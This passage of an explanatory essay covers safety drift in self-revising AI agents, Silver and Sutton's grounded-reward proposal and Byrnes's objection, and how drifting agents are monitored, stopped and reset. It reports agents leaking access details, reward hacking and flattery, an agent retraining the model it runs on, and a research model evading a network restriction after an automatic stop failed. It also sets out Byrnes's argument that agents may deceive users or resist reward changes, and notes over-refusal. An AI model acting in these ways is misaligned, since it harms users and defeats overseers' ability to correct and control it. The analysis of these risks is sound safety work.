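So the content of the experience mattered much more than the length of the prompt. Retrieving more experiences at once made the agents even less safe. Zhao and colleagues explain that a record of finished tasks shows an agent how to act but never when to stop. This fits the earlier finding that models imitate the attempts in their prompts much more than they respond to the scores. When the stored experience included refusals, the agents became safer but also turned down harmless requests.

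Some of the increase in unsafe behavior came from greater competence rather than lost caution. In simulated household tasks, between 18% and 39% of the newly unsafe cases, depending on the model, arose because the stored examples helped the agent format its commands correctly. Before that, formatting errors had been part of the reason these agents were harmless.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, September 2026) compared each self-revising agent with a copy that could not revise itself. The agents worked as personal assistants for a fictional user, with email, health and financial records. They received feedback on whether they had completed each task, but never on whether they had done so safely. The self-revising agents completed more tasks in all but one comparison, but they also made safety errors that their unchanging copies did not. In one example, an instruction that had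 been useful in an earlier task led the agent to disclose access details that the recipient did not need.

The unchanging copies look better here than they might elsewhere, because the researchers kept safety tasks that those copies had passed and then searched for variations on which the self-revising agents failed. This method is good for testing whether drift can happen, but it doesn't measure how often it does. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey from October, concludes that nobody has established how common drift is without an attacker. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) argues that safety must decay in any closed society of agents that receives no outside feedback. The survey notes that this result depends on formal assumptions, and most commercial agents do receive outside feedback.

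### Silver and Sutton's proposal and Byrnes's objection

A better reward might help if feedback on task completion alone is too narrow. David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, proposed one in their April 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argued that AI trained on human data has trouble going beyond what people already know, and that future agents should learn mainly from their own long experience of the world.

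Their agents would also learn from grounded rewards, which measure what an action caused. An expert who reads a recipe and rates it is guessing. Someone who eats the cake and reports that it was delicious supplies a grounded reward. The user's goal would determine which measurements count:

reward = f(measurements from the world, the user's goal)

The reward function f might combine heart rate, sleep and steps walked for a user who wants to get fitter, or use exam results for one who wants to learn Spanish. The user's satisfaction would then adjust f over time. This reward is less fixed than hunger or pain because its designers want people to be able to correct it.

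Byrnes replied within weeks that the essay leaves the hardest problem, the choice of reward, unsolved. A sufficiently capable agent could raise the fitness score by falsifying the readings, or the Spanish score by obtaining the exam paper. Using the user's satisfaction to correct these faults gives the agent a reason to deceive or manipulate them. An agent that wants its current reward also has a reason to stop anyone from changing it.

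Silver and Sutton had partly anticipated this. They wrote that people could change a flawed reward as soon as they became concerned, much as managers revise a target when employees start to game it. In their example, people could correct an agent told to make paperclips long before it used up the Earth's resources. They added that experiments in the physical world take time, which may slow progress enough for people to react.

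The evidence from Composer supports them so far. Composer exploited its reward, but its developers noticed and made fairly simple repairs. Byrnes's objection concerns agents that can hide what they are doing, and nobody has reported that Composer tried to do so. The flattering GPT-4o update is less reassuring, because users who enjoy being flattered will not correct a reward for flattery.

Byrnes hopes to give AI something like human social drives. A reader asked what would happen if the world changed faster than anyone could revise those drives. Byrnes answered that people might accept whatever such an AI came to want, as each generation accepts that its children will choose differently. The reader objected that past generations could do little that was irreversible, so their descendants could repair their mistakes, while a powerful AI might leave nothing to repair. Byrnes agreed that the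 danger was serious, and described his approach as possibly the least bad option rather than a great plan.

### Stopping and resetting a learner that drifts

If an agent drifts, a developer can stop it, read its notes and restore a saved copy, none of which evolution could do for a person. Developers can also run an unchanging copy alongside the learning agent, as Das and colleagues did, and compare the two.

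These powers are useful only if somebody notices the drift. A safety test before release is not enough because a model that keeps updating soon has different weights from the one that was tested, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out. Occasional tests can also miss a sudden change. Shao and colleagues tested their refund agent every ten rounds, and the result from round 50 still looked good just before the agent failed. Das and colleagues found that monitoring an agent's written reasoning caught much of the unsafe behaviour with few false alarms, although OpenAI's earlier experiment suggests that developers should not train the agent to keep that reasoning free of signs of unsafe behaviour.

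The update must also be reversible. Deleting one bad note may not be enough if the agent has since written others that build on it. Restoring the whole memory from an earlier date is safer but discards everything useful the agent has learned since. Neither method can undo actions the agent has already taken, such as paying a refund or sending a private record to a stranger.

An agent may change itself without its developer's knowledge. TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* describes a test by the security company Irregular in which an agent was told to fix an application's wrong answers. The agent retrained the model behind the application, which was also the model the agent ran on.

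Attempts to stop a system can also fail. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI research model, still in training, got around a network restriction. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents*, the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic stop did not work, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until engineers ended it by hand.
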